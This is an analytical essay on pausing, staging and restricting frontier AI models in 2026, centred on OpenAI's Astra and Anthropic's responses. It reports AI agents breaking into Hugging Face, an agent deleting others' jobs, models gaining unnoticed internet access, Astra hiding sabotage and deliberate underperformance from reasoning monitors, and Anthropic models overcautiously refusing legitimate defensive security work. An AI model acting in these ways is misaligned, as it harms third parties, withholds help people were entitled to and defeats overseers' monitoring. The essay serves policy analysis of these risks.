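Refusing to release a model gives no protection against harm that starts inside the company. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and for producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping such a model in-house prevents criminals from using it through an account, but a spy could still steal it and a misaligned model could still sabotage the company's research. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects sabotage to become a concern first inside AI companies, where a model could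 influence the training and testing of its successors.

Monitoring has gaps too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was monitoring the employee's AI use, and staff noticed only because the agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident.

In April 2026, Anthropic began a staged release of Claude Mythos Preview, limiting access to selected defenders because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). In June it instead blocked some of a model's abilities for general users by releasing the model in two forms (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards against high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos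 5, for approved partners, runs without the cyber safeguards. Neither method works once a developer has published a model for download.

For the grid, blocking an ability could mean letting the controller recommend commands but not send them. A staged release would start with one region. Suppose the country has ten equal regions, so one region would save 40 million euros a year. If the controller fails there, the other nine still have human operators and can help restart the region within 2 days, so the failure costs 2 billion euros. The break-even probability of failure is then 1 in 50. Even the planners' worst estimate is lower than that, so the trial is worthwhile.

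The neighbouring regions are a fall-back, and each one that switches to AI control weakens it. Once all ten have switched and dismissed their operators, break-even returns to 1 in 500. A first year without incident would therefore not be enough to justify widening the trial.

A halt can last for a fixed period or until the developer meets a condition. A fixed period is easy to enforce, but it ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. A condition can keep a halt in force for as long as the danger lasts, but if it is badly worded, nobody may ever be able to meet it. It would be better to combine the two by keeping the halt in force until the developer meets the condition and requiring whoever judges whether the condition is met to publish, on set dates, what is still missing.

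### Why OpenAI held back Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI held back a model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, because it could not tell how dangerous the model was. Under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

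On 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its Astra model. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. A White House official said that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

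OpenAI described wider pauses on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence about the model's behaviour. Many tasks involving Astra were also waiting to move to more secure systems.

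Uncertainty about Astra was only part of the reason for these wider pauses. OpenAI had begun halting research immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when the danger was no longer hypothetical. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that particular incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But a spokesperson later said that everything had stopped after Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. The restrictions of 7 August are therefore a much clearer example of precaution than the two-week pause.

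Tests over the next three weeks confirmed the danger, and on 1 September OpenAI rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. On that test, Astra did far better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by human experts, it broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

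OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, and it now declared Astra safe enough to release. The evidence had established what the model could do, but the decision to release it depended on whether the safeguards would hold. OpenAI uses three kinds of safeguards: training the model to behave well, monitoring what it does, and limiting the systems it can reach. These are some of the results the company published.

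| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful cyber requests designed to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to attack off-limits systems when given a very hard task | 56% of tests | No attempts |
| Serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many flags |
| Keeps incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning | Less able | More able |

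The first three rows show improvement, but they do not rule out rare failures. If OpenAI had run 100 tests with off-limits systems and seen no attempts, it could rule out only an attempt rate above about 3 per cent. With a 91.5 per cent refusal rate, an attacker who made eight independent attempts would get past the model at least once about half the time, although OpenAI has further filters outside the model. On 9 September the company revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

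The last row is the most troubling because monitors detect bad intentions by reading the model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could hide deliberate underperformance when testers told it to evade the monitors, and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI replies that it found this mostly by instructing the model to misbehave, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. That is a fair point, but a low count of detected misbehaviour is less reassuring if the monitors miss more of it.

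Monitoring also has to be fast enough for the harm in question. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system picking up a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is much faster than the week the company took to discover the Hugging Face break-in, but it would be too slow for balancing a power grid, which can fail in seconds. Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

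OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It staged the release and blocked some abilities for most users. Selected organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, got the strongest cyber abilities.

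Reactions to the August pauses were mostly favourable, with reservations. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner calls the pause a positive sign and argues that companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than set a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, expects market pressure to influence how long such efforts last. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and thinks companies still lack serious preventive controls.

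Adler's criticism is hard to answer. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the results, and it was rewriting the framework at the same time. It had promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, but none of them could have stopped the release.

### How Anthropic and the US government responded to uncertainty

Four days before OpenAI described its wider pauses, Anthropic concluded that its own most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report of 14 August, according to Axios's summary of the report. Anthropic also concluded that the benefits of its work on AI outweighed the risks. Mowshowitz sees some merit in its reasons, which include its safeguards, its openness about its mistakes and its support for safety laws, but points out that the company cannot be objective about its own work. He also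 doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, because its models had gained internet access by mistake during tests and nobody had noticed until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review.

The two companies differed less in practice. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and had suspended outside cyber tests of them. Most of this work had resumed, but some high-risk training was still awaiting review.

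In April, before any of these incidents, Anthropic had also frozen all changes to its training tasks for about a month because staff were adding tasks faster than anyone could check them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for faults such as rewarding a model for cheating, and each repaired task had to pass a new review before anyone could use it again. The halt was well designed because it stopped the activity causing the problem and had a test for resuming that staff could apply task by task.

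GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind, without lowering its existing protections. The new policy commits the company to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also commits Anthropic to delay if every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show strong safety measures that Anthropic can't yet match. Both commitments require information about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack. They are therefore least likely to apply in a close and secretive race, when a pause might be most needed.

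In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It released the model with its stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, rather than halting, although it had not established that the model needed them. Safeguards suited this risk because the harm would come from users, and filters can block a dangerous answer before it reaches them. Filters would do much less to stop a model that attacked other systems during training.

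In 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. A government can consider risks to the whole country that a company might neglect, but a request leaves the final decision with the company. In August, Axios reported that the government had not published the details of its voluntary review process, so outsiders could not know what evidence would satisfy it.

### If rivals continue

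The usual objection to a halt is that competitors will carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that see a possible need to slow down but cannot risk doing it alone. Anthropic argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

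Suppose three companies each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with their next model, for a combined risk of about 3 per cent. One of them pauses and cuts its own risk to 0.1 per cent. If the other two carry on unchanged, the combined risk falls to about 2.1 per cent. The pause increases the combined risk only if it leads each of the others to raise its own risk above about 1.45 per cent.

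A lone pause is less effective when rivals continue, but that alone does not make it harmful. A company that argues its pause would do harm needs some evidence that pausing would make its rivals' models much more dangerous, for example by drawing customers and researchers to a less careful company. OpenAI delayed Astra by some weeks and still released it in the same week that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their own models. That suggests a company can pause briefly without falling far behind, but it is weak evidence about a pause of a year.

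A joint halt would remove much of the competitive problem. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, other developers should also pause related work, and all should resume only after meeting agreed safety standards. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities. The main difficulty is agreeing on which abilities are dangerous enough to justify a pause.

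On 3 September 2026, five state legislators behind AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California urged companies to negotiate such an arrangement immediately, with outsiders checking compliance. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues write that AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act. They want companies to work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems. But safety and capability have no common unit of measurement, so companies could argue indefinitely about whether they had met the condition.

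Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competition law might also prevent the companies from agreeing to pause. An agreement between rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel even when its purpose is to prevent a disaster. A government could solve this by granting an exemption or by ordering the pause itself.

Each company would also need to know that the others had really stopped. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, two senior figures at Anthropic, have proposed a system of checks to prevent a developer from secretly getting ahead during a joint slowdown (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the company has understated how difficult control would be.

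An agreement to halt only the largest training runs would be much easier to verify than one that also covered smaller runs, but it would slow progress less. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas, and an inspector could probably tell whether a run of that size had stopped. OpenAI continued with smaller runs while its largest was on hold, and what researchers learn from small runs can make the next large one more powerful.

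### Defenders and resilience

A halt can also deprive defenders of tools they need. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but the models were overcautious and refused. It used an open Chinese model instead, according to Forlini. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its limits on Astra will prevent some legitimate security work. OpenAI argues that without adequate safeguards, the same abilities would help attackers.

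This is a strong objection to blocking an ability for everyone, but a weaker one to a staged release that begins with defenders. The first group will still leave out most organisations that might be attacked. OpenAI did not name the companies in its group, and a small firm outside it would have no time to apply during a break-in. Developers who restrict cyber abilities should therefore give victims of an attack a quick way to prove who they are and get help.

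Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. If they are right about the pace, there may be time to repair software and train staff before dangerous uses spread.

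The grid supports their case for resilience. Staffed control rooms cut the loss from a failure by nine-tenths, whatever its cause, and let the country keep most of the savings. Resilience also works when a foreign developer ignores a halt. But some harms occur before organisations change. Hugging Face had not adopted the agents that broke into it. And a society cannot recover from a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently takes control away from people.

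Resilience also needs money from people who may not benefit from the technology, and societies often fail to provide it. Anthropic (2026), in its policy proposals to the US government, acknowledges that no actor can build resilience alone. A developer that releases a model on the grounds that society can cope is therefore relying on other people's spending, and should be able to show that they have spent the money.

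### Calls to halt the whole field

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories argue that companies may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition deters any company or country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing progress, but they do not call for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

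The signatories accept the objection about rivals and treat it as the problem to solve. They ask for relatively little, because building the means to halt requires far less sacrifice than halting, and it keeps a choice open until people know more. However, they do not specify what evidence should trigger a slowdown or end one. Support is also narrower than a reader might infer from the number of signatories. By one count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, though many of the signatories were senior.

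Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks the letter is too mild. He says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and the rest put it above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argues, the authorities would close it at once. The comparison is persuasive about who should carry the burden of proof but less helpful about what to do next, because one authority can close a bridge and drivers can take another road.

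An earlier open letter did call for a halt. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published it in October 2025, and it had more than 50,000 signatories by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. Under these conditions, scientists and the public would decide when the prohibition ends. But informed people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than 100, so scientific agreement could take decades and the prohibition might in effect be permanent.

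In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The rationale for banning precursors is that by the time anyone confirms that a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to stop it. But precursor traits are much harder to define narrowly. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. That month Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

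Public Citizen and other nonprofits are trying to block further development of the most advanced AI models through the courts, without new legislation. On 12 November 2026 they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported that month. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

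Those warnings are good evidence that the people who know the systems best cannot say how large the risk could be, but they do not by themselves establish that development is unlawful. If the nonprofits win, the court will still have to decide which training runs to stop and what would let them restart, with no agreed technical standard to apply. Developers outside the lawsuit could continue. A ruling based on public warnings could also lead company leaders to stop giving them, which would leave governments with less information when they next have to decide on a halt.
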